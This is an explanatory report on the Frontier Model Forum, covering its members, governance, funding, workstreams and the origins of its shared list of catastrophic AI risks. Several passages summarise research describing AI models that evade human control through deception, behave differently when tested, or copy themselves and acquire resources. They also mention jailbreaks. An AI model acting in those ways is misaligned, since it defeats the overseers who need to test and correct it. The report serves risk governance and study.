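# The Frontier Model Forum and the shared list of catastrophic AI risks

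## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what does it do?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association of large AI developers. Its six members build or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and fund the Forum to develop common practices for keeping those models safe and secure. In June 2025 it reported that developers were converging on three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Laws and government testing bodies use similar lists. Without knowing what kind of body the Forum is and what it can require anyone to do, it is hard to judge whether officials took their lists from the companies, the companies took theirs from officials, or both drew on an older source.

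### Founding and members

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, days after leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. CNN (2023) described developers as coalescing around voluntary guardrails ahead of an expected push by US and European Union lawmakers that autumn to craft binding legislation. The founders gave the Forum three jobs, which remain its formal mandates: to identify best practice, to advance safety research, and to share information among companies, governments and outside groups.

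The definition of a frontier developer has changed since the Forum's launch. In the launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, that includes only models that haven't been released yet. The current definition, on the Forum's *Our mission* page, covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A company whose newest model trails today's leader therefore still qualifies if that model outperforms all those that have been in wide use for a year. The Forum says it chose this threshold to let in more firms that could contribute.

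Only two companies, Amazon and Meta, have joined the Forum since its founding, both on 20 May 2024. Membership was unchanged on 4 June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to Congress. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A newer release, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes statements from executives at every member except Meta, though this is weak evidence that Meta has left. All six members are American. xAI, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are not members, and when the Forum writes of an "industry consensus", it has direct access only to its six members' views.

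### Who runs it, who pays, and what it can enforce

The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations. Chris Meserole has run it since October 2023. Reuters (2023) reported that he came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had directed work on AI and emerging technology. An operating board of company representatives oversees him. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names one person from each member: Nicole Foster (Amazon Web Services), Michael Sellitto (Anthropic), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Polina Zvyagina (Meta), Natasha Crampton (Microsoft) and Sasha Baker (OpenAI). Four of the six have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, so those who oversee the Forum's account of AI risk are largely people whose day job is dealing with governments.

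The founders also promised an outside advisory board, drawn from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, an early page about its plans. The September 2024 version of its *Our mission* page still included plans for a "global advisory board". The current version describes a director and a board of member firms but doesn't mention an advisory board.

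Members' fees pay for all this, and the sums are small. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for its 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, and spent more than half of its budget on programmes in both years. If the six companies paid equally, the 2025 total would come to $500,000 each.

A firm that wants to join has to clear three tests, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out:

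- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a safety record. That means acknowledging in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publishing its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, supporting outside safety research, and having a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's release.
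- It must take part in the Forum's work and fund it for at least three years.

Because the second test uses the word "may", a company has to show only that its process could stop a release, not that it ever has. The published criteria also don't give the Forum any power to audit a member afterwards, fine it, or overrule a decision to release a model. Any leverage the Forum has comes from deciding which companies to admit. A member that ignores a Forum recommendation loses nothing except perhaps some standing with its peers. Three of the members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to want something firmer, since they reportedly hope to launch a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

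The Forum also has a policy against lobbying, although its tax category would allow it. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law. He did not endorse any bill, but this was still policy advice from a body funded by the regulated companies. The distinction between informing officials and persuading them is less clear than the no-lobbying policy suggests.

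### The workstreams

The Forum organises its expert work into what it calls workstreams. A Frontier Model Forum progress update of 29 August 2024 announced the first five, on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI models, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. The evaluations workstream has since gone from the list, and its briefs now appear on the page of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. The nuclear one is recent. It was missing from the annual report of December 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum had added it to its website by mid-March 2026. By June the menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page listed these five:

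| Workstream | Began | An early publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Bio | By August 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, December 2024 |
| AI-Cyber | By August 2024 | *AI for Cyber Defense*, November 2024 |
| AI Security | By August 2024 | *Foundational Security Practices*, July 2024 |
| Frontier Frameworks | By August 2024 | *Components of Safety Frameworks*, November 2024 |
| AI-Nuclear | Between December 2025 and March 2026 | *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, January 2026 |

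AI-Cyber and AI Security are easy to confuse. AI-Cyber covers what attackers could do to other people's computers with a model's help, while AI Security covers how a developer keeps attackers away from the model.

Frontier Frameworks deals with the field's main instrument, the frontier AI framework, which is a developer's published set of rules for identifying, testing and limiting the most severe risks of its most capable models. A framework might, for example, commit a company to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to withhold the model if that ability is too great. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, a meeting of governments and developers, every member promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit the following February.

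CBRN covers any use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as weapons. For example, a model that coached a user through making a nerve agent would pose a chemical risk. The Forum has one workstream for biology and one for nuclear matters, but none named for chemical or radiological weapons.

The larger gap is autonomy. Of the three kinds of risk on which the Forum reported agreement in June 2025, only AI systems acting against human intentions have no workstream. The Forum's mission statement also omits them, listing only CBRN and advanced cyber threats as examples of the significant risks the Forum works on. The Forum may still work on autonomy through Frontier Frameworks, which covers all risks, but there is no visible equivalent of the standing group of experts that biology has had since 2024.

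### How talk among experts becomes a published text

The Frontier Model Forum groups the texts on its *Publications* page under several headings, and a text's heading is the first thing to check when judging how much weight to give its statements.

Issue briefs are the most common type of publication, with 18 between October 2023 and July 2026. Each sets out early thinking on a single topic, often with "preliminary" or "early" in the title. A Frontier Model Forum brief of May 2026 distinguishes voluntary information sharing, which can be informal and continuous, from incident reporting, which means formal notification. The five technical reports, four of them from April to August 2025, are more detailed and explain how companies with different structures can put a frontier AI framework into practice. The June 2025 report on the three kinds of risk is one of them. The only research update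 so far, from January 2026, covers nuclear security.

Unlike all of these, public comments are addressed to a US agency that has asked for views. The Forum has submitted five, including responses to a draft guideline on misuse risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to the government's call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The comments are the obvious place to start tracing whether the Forum's wording reached officials, because each has a date and a known recipient.

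The Forum's work on biology shows most clearly how its discussions become publications. The Forum set up an internal standing group of biosafety experts from its member firms. Every two months, it brought them together with outside specialists in a working group to discuss threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum says these meetings led to three issue briefs. It describes one as preliminary thinking "across FMF member firms" about which test results to publish and which to keep private. Work on evaluations drew on both interviews and workshops. Drafts are reviewed before publication.

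The Forum recently gave outsiders a formal way to comment on its work. It released Version 1.0 of its jailbreak framework, a method for rating the danger of different ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and invited public comments until 21 December 2026. It will consider them "in consultation with our members".

The Forum does not publish any record of disagreement. Its publications list has no heading for minutes, votes or dissenting notes. When a brief reports an emerging consensus, a reader cannot tell whether six companies started with the same view, four persuaded the other two, or they chose wording loose enough for all of them to accept. Only the members' own frameworks can help readers tell these cases apart.

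### Sharing information and funding research

Competitors who swap information about their products can run into antitrust law. The Forum spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of an exchange and the legal protections for it. Every member then signed, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public on 28 March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and covers three sorts of information:

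- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid) or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including details about the attackers.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and "model autonomy".

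The Forum has no workstream on autonomy, but its members' private channel covers it. Members thought autonomy worth warning each other about before the Forum published its June 2025 list.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that members have shared all three sorts of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the channel to draft guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies share information weekly or have done so only a handful of times. The Forum's founding mandate also included sharing with governments, but its next step is a pilot with other frontier AI companies, with further channels to governments to follow "as needed".

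The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for research done outside the member companies. The four founding companies and several philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set it up in late 2023, and it is now a $12 million initiative. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

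One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, for which the non-profit SecureBio put together 322 questions, many with original photographs and micrographs, to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. By funding tests like this, the Forum can influence which dangers the field measures without writing any rules. An independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum, an industry body, took over the management itself.

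### Three things that companies can agree on

Two more terms come up often in this work. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If a biology student can complete two steps of a ten-step procedure with a search engine and six with a model, the uplift is four steps. A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a developer has to take action, such as running more tests or adding safeguards. For example, a company might decide not to sell a model that can take a novice through most of that procedure until the model reliably refuses to.

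The Forum often describes its aim as harmonisation. Its side event at the Paris summit in February 2025 had "Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches" in the title. Harmonisation can mean agreeing on the names of the risks, their definitions, or the level at which a developer must act, and agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Two developers can both truthfully say they follow the industry's shared list of catastrophic risks and still make opposite decisions about the same kind of model. Suppose both list "cyber", but one means attacks on power grids and water systems, while the other also counts ransomware against a small business. Even if both adopt the narrower meaning, they might act at different points. The first might tighten its safeguards as soon as a model gives an amateur substantial help with an attack on a power grid, while the second waits until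 a model can carry out the whole attack alone. If a new model helps amateurs a great deal but can't complete the attack unaided, the first company would hold it back and the second would sell it.

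## Where did the list of biological, cyber and autonomy risks come from?

When the Forum reported in June 2025 that developers agreed on three kinds of catastrophic risk, the list was already about two years old. Between May and December 2023, researchers, companies and governments published at least seven texts on the worst things that advanced AI models might do. All seven include biological dangers, cyberattacks and some form of losing human control over AI. The Forum didn't publish a risk taxonomy until December 2024, so it cannot have invented the list as an organisation, but its founding members or the officials they were talking to might have.

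### Two research papers

The earliest of the seven, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), urged developers to test which dangerous acts a model is capable of and how likely it is to perform them without being asked. It defined extreme risks as those that could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or badly disrupt the social and political order.

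"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Biology is included under weapons acquisition rather than listed separately, with the example of a model that could assemble a bioweapon with human help. Several of the capabilities concern autonomy. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of its local environment, earn money, use it to rent computing power and run many other AI systems. A model with situational awareness can tell whether people are testing it or using it for real, and can behave differently in each case.

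The authors deliberately left out harms that depend mostly on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, and harms from models that are simply bad at important jobs. The Forum's later list doesn't cover them either.

Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at companies that would found the Forum two months later, ten of them at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities, think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested models for dangerous abilities.

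Seven of the 21 also put their names to a second paper, in early July. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for any general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They offered four examples of such capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each person
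- offensive cyber abilities that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

This is much closer to the later list than the nine rows from May were, but it wasn't settled yet. The paper's introduction gives a shorter set of examples that leaves out cyber.

This time, only eight of the 24 authors gave a developer as an affiliation (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm), and one more had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest included academics, think-tank researchers and two people from a law firm. According to a note on the first page, an author's name doesn't commit their employer to anything, and some of the content is consistent with that. The authors thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and considered requiring developers to get a government licence.

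The people thanked for feedback in the acknowledgements include four who co-wrote the May paper but not this one, and Chris Meserole, who was running the Forum three months later.

### What companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), described the administration as having brokered them. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and it applies only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangers, a practice known as red-teaming, and to pay particular attention to five areas:

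- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to developing or obtaining a weapon
- cyber capabilities, including help with finding and exploiting flaws in software
- what happens when a model can use tools and other systems, including physical ones
- whether a model can copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Governments had worried about weapons, hacking and discrimination long before ChatGPT, but self-replication, in which a model copies itself, was a concern of AI safety researchers. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper by Shevlane and colleagues, had described a very similar risk two months earlier.

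In the second commitment, the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards and best practices. Such a body could also help them share information about emerging risks and attempts to get around safeguards, and run technical working groups. Five days later, the four founding companies launched the Frontier Model Forum with much the same purposes.

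Four competitors are unlikely to agree on a new association, its aims and its membership rules in five days, so they must have been planning the forum while they negotiated the White House commitments, or before. Either officials asked for a forum during the talks and the companies started work at once, or the companies already wanted one and welcomed its inclusion in the commitments. They had a reason to want it there. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that White House endorsement of information sharing might ease worries about antitrust law. The published text doesn't show who suggested the clause, because both sides had to agree to it.

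The companies also had plenty of choice in how they kept this promise. They could have joined an existing body, and the White House text cites a government product, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, as an example of the relevant standards. The clause covers future standards on "red-teaming, safety, and societal risks", so it didn't limit the forum to catastrophes. Yet none of the Forum's five workstreams deals with bias or discrimination, and the founders seem to have chosen that narrower focus themselves.

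### Anthropic's policy and the executive order

Anthropic was the first developer to build company rules around such a list, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The Frontier Model Forum traces frontier AI frameworks back to this policy and to a document from the same month by METR, the testing organisation then called ARC Evals.

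Anthropic counted an event as a catastrophe if a model directly caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It named two sources of such risk. One was misuse, with CBRN and cyber threats as examples. The other was autonomy and replication, where a model might spread and act against its designers' intentions even if nobody meant to misuse it. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other parts of its work. Apart from self-improvement, Anthropic's list of risks is essentially the one the Forum published 21 months later.

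Anthropic tied its safeguards to the two sources. It promised to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. A model would need the next level of safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided.

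Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and wrote that the policy followed the spirit of an approach that ARC Evals was developing with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper. It also credited emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, created a legal category called the dual-use foundation model. It covered large general-purpose models that were very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model that met this definition was still covered if its developer added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that this was because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove them.

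The order's drafters gave three examples of these tasks. One is "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which is so close to Anderljung and colleagues' phrase "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" that it can hardly be a coincidence. The weapons example seems to combine two texts from July. Anderljung and colleagues had been concerned about non-experts who could "design and synthesize" weapons, and the companies' commitments had mentioned "barriers to entry" and the acquisition and use of weapons. The order includes all of these elements. Its cyber example, automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, is also close to a footnote in the July paper.

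Either the drafters worked from the paper, or somebody advised on both. The two lists differ, though. The drafters' definition omits disinformation and includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not among the July paper's examples. The drafters also told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats and for threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The definition introduces its three examples with "such as", so it isn't limited to them.

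President Trump's administration rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order, which was the closest official match to the Forum's list, was therefore no longer in force when the Forum reported its consensus five months later.

### Bletchley, OpenAI and Seoul

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union met in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, distinguishes intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories, who included China and the United States, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. They didn't mention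 nuclear or chemical weapons, or models that copy themselves.

OpenAI published its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. The company tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy included self-replication and the ability to do AI research, since a model that could do such research alone might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

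OpenAI also explained how it chose its risk categories, which few of the others did. It looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would have to set off. It admitted that it had grouped some risks together partly for convenience, that it wanted a short list, and that the list was almost certainly incomplete. The number of categories therefore depended partly on how OpenAI wanted to organise its testing.

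OpenAI shared this list with two governments before publishing the full framework built on it. An update it prepared for the UK summit included cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. *Aleksander Madry Statement*, submitted as written evidence to the US Senate, gave almost the same four risks on OpenAI's behalf while the company was still writing the framework. But OpenAI also presented the framework as one way of keeping its July promises to the White House.

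At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for unacceptable risks and explain how they would stay within them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The commitments referred to "severe risks" without naming any category. A separate statement by 27 nations included one example, AI helping people to develop or use biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

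### Where the lists of 2023 agree

| Text | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy or control | Persuasion or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Weapons in general; bioweapon as example | Yes | Self-proliferation, AI development, situational awareness | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Biological, chemical | Yes | Evading human control | Yes |
| White House commitments, July | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | No |
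| Anthropic, September | CBRN | Yes | Autonomy and replication | No |
| White House order, October | CBRN | Yes | Evading human control or oversight | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | Biotechnology | Yes | Problems of control | As a risk that AI may amplify |
| OpenAI, December | CBRN | Yes | Self-replication, AI research | Yes |

The column on autonomy is the least uniform. A model could copy itself onto other computers or deceive its developers without doing the other, so a company that tests only for copying would miss a model that deceives its developers while staying on their servers. Self-improvement, which is half of the Forum's later definition of advanced autonomous behaviour, appears in only two of these lists, Shevlane and colleagues' and OpenAI's.

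The lists differed on persuasion. Both research papers and OpenAI counted it among the gravest dangers, while Anthropic and the drafters of the executive order left it out of their core lists within six weeks of each other. OpenAI later announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. If OpenAI had kept persuasion in the framework, the Forum might well have reported four domains in 2025.

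Most of the lists rest on a simpler division between people misusing a model and a model acting against people's intentions. Shevlane and colleagues built their paper on this division, Anthropic used it to organise its policy, and the Bletchley signatories adopted it. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are examples of misuse, while autonomy is the other half of the division, which may be why it fits so poorly beside them as a third "domain".

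### Three explanations

One explanation is that companies chose which risks to list and governments adopted their choices. Staff of the future Forum members wrote most of the May paper and a good part of the July one. Anthropic published the combination of CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks six weeks before Biden signed his order, and OpenAI sent its categories to officials in London and Washington.

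In the second account, governments led. Two months before any developer had published a framework, American officials got developers to promise to test for biological, cyber and self-replication risks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI tied their frameworks to those promises. Officials also edited what researchers gave them, as they did with disinformation and nuclear weapons.

Alternatively, both sides may have drawn on the same researchers. Seven people contributed to both papers, phrases from the second appeared in the executive order, and Christiano helped write the first and later helped inspire Anthropic's policy. Many of the ideas were older than the papers. Shevlane and colleagues cited work from 2018 on the dangers of misuse and from 2022 on models that escape oversight.

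The dates rule out a few simple explanations. The Forum's taxonomies came more than a year after the order and the Bletchley Declaration, so they can't have been the source of either. Anthropic can't have copied its list from the order, which was published later. The White House can't have copied its July list from a company's published framework, because no company had published one yet.

A document's release date doesn't show when people first discussed its contents. Officials and companies negotiated the July commitments in private, and each side could have brought drafts, advisers and ideas that were never made public. The inclusion of biological and cyber risks is little evidence of who influenced whom, because security officials had worried about both for decades and would probably have put them on any list.

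Autonomy is better evidence. It had a small, identifiable set of advocates, and the order's phrase about evading human control traces back to the May paper, which some of them wrote. The third explanation, a shared source, therefore fits best here. But 13 of the paper's 21 authors worked for companies that went on to found the Forum, so the shared source was also partly an industry source, and the third explanation isn't neutral between the other two.

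The period after 2023 is a fairer test of who was leading, because by then the Forum had its own staff and publications. If the industry was leading through the Forum, definitions that first appeared in Forum texts should later appear in laws and official guidance. If governments were leading, official lists should change first and the Forum's should follow. If both were still relying on the researchers' papers from 2023, their texts should stay closer to those papers than to each other's later additions.

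## How does the Forum decide which risks count as catastrophic?

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June 2025) is the main public account of what the six member companies treat as a catastrophic risk. The Forum presents it as a survey of common practice, so much of it records what the companies had already decided. It also gives reasons for those decisions, and a company could apply the same reasons to a danger that no company has listed yet.

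Many developers already have general policies that cover a broad range of AI risks. A frontier AI framework adds to these policies and may require a company to stop developing a model or keep it off the market. These measures are unusually drastic, so the Forum needs a way to decide which risks warrant them.

### The four features

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that share four features:

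- Heightened marginal risk means that the model adds danger beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that is only about as useful to a poisoner as a search engine doesn't qualify. One that lets unskilled people build chemical weapons, which used to take the resources of a state, does. So does one that creates an entirely new kind of risk.
- Severity and scale means severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The Forum sets no number of deaths, and it acknowledges that developers have no standard figure.
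- Credibility means that there is a believable route from the model to the disaster. The route can be an unlikely one if the disaster would be bad enough.
- Velocity and irreversibility means that the harm could happen at once, or that nobody could undo it once it had started. Such risks usually give too little warning for a developer to react in time.

The last feature best explains why frameworks exist. If a model causes harm slowly, its developer can notice and fix or withdraw the model. But withdrawing a model doesn't stop a virus that is already spreading, so the developer has to act before release.

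Two of the features are imprecise, though. The Forum writes "instantaneous" or "irreversible", so a harm needs to be only one of the two. A blackout is sudden but engineers can repair it, while a slow collapse of trust in elections might be permanent. The Forum also sets no minimum for how credible a risk must be. It admits that developers have little evidence about how these harms would come about and warns them against becoming too speculative, but it doesn't say what counts as too speculative.

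### A scale taken from emergency planners

The Forum looked to two governments to define "severe". It says Britain classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Those numbers come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), which rates 89 dangers, from train crashes to pandemics, on a five-point scale of impact. Each step up means about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. The bottom step covers up to eight deaths and a cost in the millions.

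The Forum simplified this scale. British planners score each risk on seven kinds of impact and combine the results. The seven are harm to human welfare (including deaths), economic damage, disruption to essential services, changes in public behaviour (including outrage), environmental damage, effects on security, and damage to international relations. An event can therefore get a high score partly for harm that can't be measured in deaths or repair costs.

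The American definition is broader still. The Forum attributes it to FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and the same wording appears in the US government's *Catastrophic Incident Annex*, part of an earlier national response plan. The definition covers extraordinary levels of casualties, damage or disruption that severely affect the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, "national morale, and/or government functions". The Forum quotes all of this, but when it describes severity in its own words a few paragraphs later, it mentions only harm to people and economic damage. An attack that discredited an election would plausibly count as catastrophic under the American definition but might not under the Forum's.

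The Forum seems to have followed governments in setting its severity threshold. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues and Anthropic had both put the economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. The Forum's figure is ten times lower and matches the top of the British scale, apart from the currency. The Forum doesn't say it took the number from the British register, but it had just cited the register and gives no other source. The 2023 texts had already defined a threshold in deaths and money, so governments supplied the level more than the idea of having one.

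The Forum also considers impact, as British planners do, but it has no comparable scale for likelihood. For malicious risks, the British planners estimate the chance of the worst plausible version happening within two years. They put a larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 1–5%. The Forum explains that engineers in older industries can count past failures, whereas estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the few numerical ones often come from asking experts.

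### Working back from a disaster

Developers look for risks with these features through threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts imagine who might use a model to cause a disaster and trace the steps that person would need to take. They can start from the disaster and ask how a model might help, or from something a model can do and ask what harm it might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining both approaches.

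The Forum gives a cyberattack that crashes a financial market as one example of a starting point. Analysts work back from the crash to the steps needed to cause it. Suppose the attackers have to get into an exchange's network, learn how its systems work without being noticed, corrupt the trading records, and stop the staff from restoring a backup. For each step, the analysts ask who can do it today and whether a model would change that. If most criminal groups fail at the first step because they can't find an unknown flaw in the exchange's software, the analysts should test whether a model can find such flaws. That test would measure the wrong ability if many groups can already get in but none understands the trading systems.

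The analysts also have to say whom the model would help. Helping a person of low or moderate skill make a known chemical weapon calls for different tests and safeguards than helping an expert develop a new biological one. To fill in the details of each scenario, developers use forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how an attack might unfold. The scenario lists the tasks, the model abilities that would help with them, and any other tools the attacker would need. Developers then use it to write tests and to set the thresholds at which they must act.

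For its February 2025 framework, Meta started from a short list of catastrophic outcomes and asked which abilities would be essential to each. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, one outcome was a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. The Frontier Model Forum cites another of Meta's examples, "PhD level proficiency in biology", as an ability that could matter for a biological weapon.

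Threat modelling was designed for cases in which somebody wants to do harm. It is less suited to harms that nobody intends, such as a hiring tool rejecting qualified women or a model pursuing a goal that it picked up in training. Analysts can still start from the model's abilities and look for accidents, and the Forum says they should. But a company that thinks mainly about what an attacker would do will mostly find deliberate misuse. The Forum acknowledges that misuse gets more attention in frontier AI frameworks than in risk management in other industries.

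### The three domains and "two or more"

The domains themselves take up less than a page of the report. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as follows:

- CBRN threats arise where a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to get or develop, by supplying specialist knowledge, identifying new agents or improving production methods. Developers worry most about people with few resources gaining abilities that only a few well-resourced groups used to have.
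- Advanced cyber threats arise where a model helps attackers to find flaws, write code that exploits them, or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The Forum's main fear is that several essential systems might fail at the same time.
- Advanced autonomous behaviour covers AI systems that act against human intentions or values, perhaps in pursuit of goals that emerged in training. It also covers systems that improve themselves rapidly, for example by taking over all the work of AI research, which could leave people too little time to deal with every other risk.

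The Forum calls the autonomy risks "entirely novel" and says they lack established methods of assessment. It doesn't say this about the other two domains, which have historical precedents.

It then reports that every member's framework includes risks in "two or more" of these domains, which is a weaker claim than agreement on three. One company could cover CBRN and cyber while another covered cyber and autonomy, so they would have only cyber in common.

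The Forum needed the looser wording because "all three" would have been false for Meta, one of its six members. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, dates Meta's framework to 3 February 2025, four months before the Forum's report. Meta defined catastrophic outcomes in only two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, which left out autonomy and the radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

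Meta has since moved towards the others. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity. The Forum's "emerging consensus" therefore fairly described where Meta was heading, but not its position in June 2025.

### Four cases

The Forum doesn't assess any single risk against all four features. The table below applies them to four harms that people often attribute to AI. The verdicts are rough, and a reasonable person could disagree with several.

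| Harm | Does AI add to the risk? | Severe enough? | Believable route? | Sudden or irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, if it helps people who would otherwise fail | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Attack on a power grid | Yes, if it helps weaker attackers | Only if the outage is very large | Yes | Sudden, mostly repairable |
| Mass manipulation of voters | Possibly | Not by deaths or money | Yes, but hard to prove | Slow to build, perhaps lasting |
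| Discrimination in hiring | Somewhat | Perhaps, by money | Yes | Neither |

An engineered pathogen best fits the definition of a catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that AI may lower barriers to creating known or novel biological threats. A virus that spreads between people can't be recalled, and British planners give both pandemics and larger CBRN attacks their highest impact score. The case is weaker on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model adds little if it only repeats what is in a textbook, or if the hard part is laboratory skill that no text can teach.

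Attacks on the power grid are a less clear case than their place on the list suggests. The UK government rates the average impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure as 3 out of 5, or "moderate", which means 41 to 200 deaths or a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. That average includes many smaller attacks. In the worst case that planners consider for electricity, an attack shuts down the whole national transmission system, and water, sewage, fuel and telephone networks start to fail as well. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as catastrophic, whatever the cause. So cyberattacks belong on the Forum's list only in their extreme form, and a company that puts every serious hack in the same category is not using the Forum's definition.

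The same guide supports the claim about marginal risk, since it describes AI as making cyberattacks faster and lowering the barrier to entry. That might help a criminal gang a lot, but it adds little for a state that could already black out a country.

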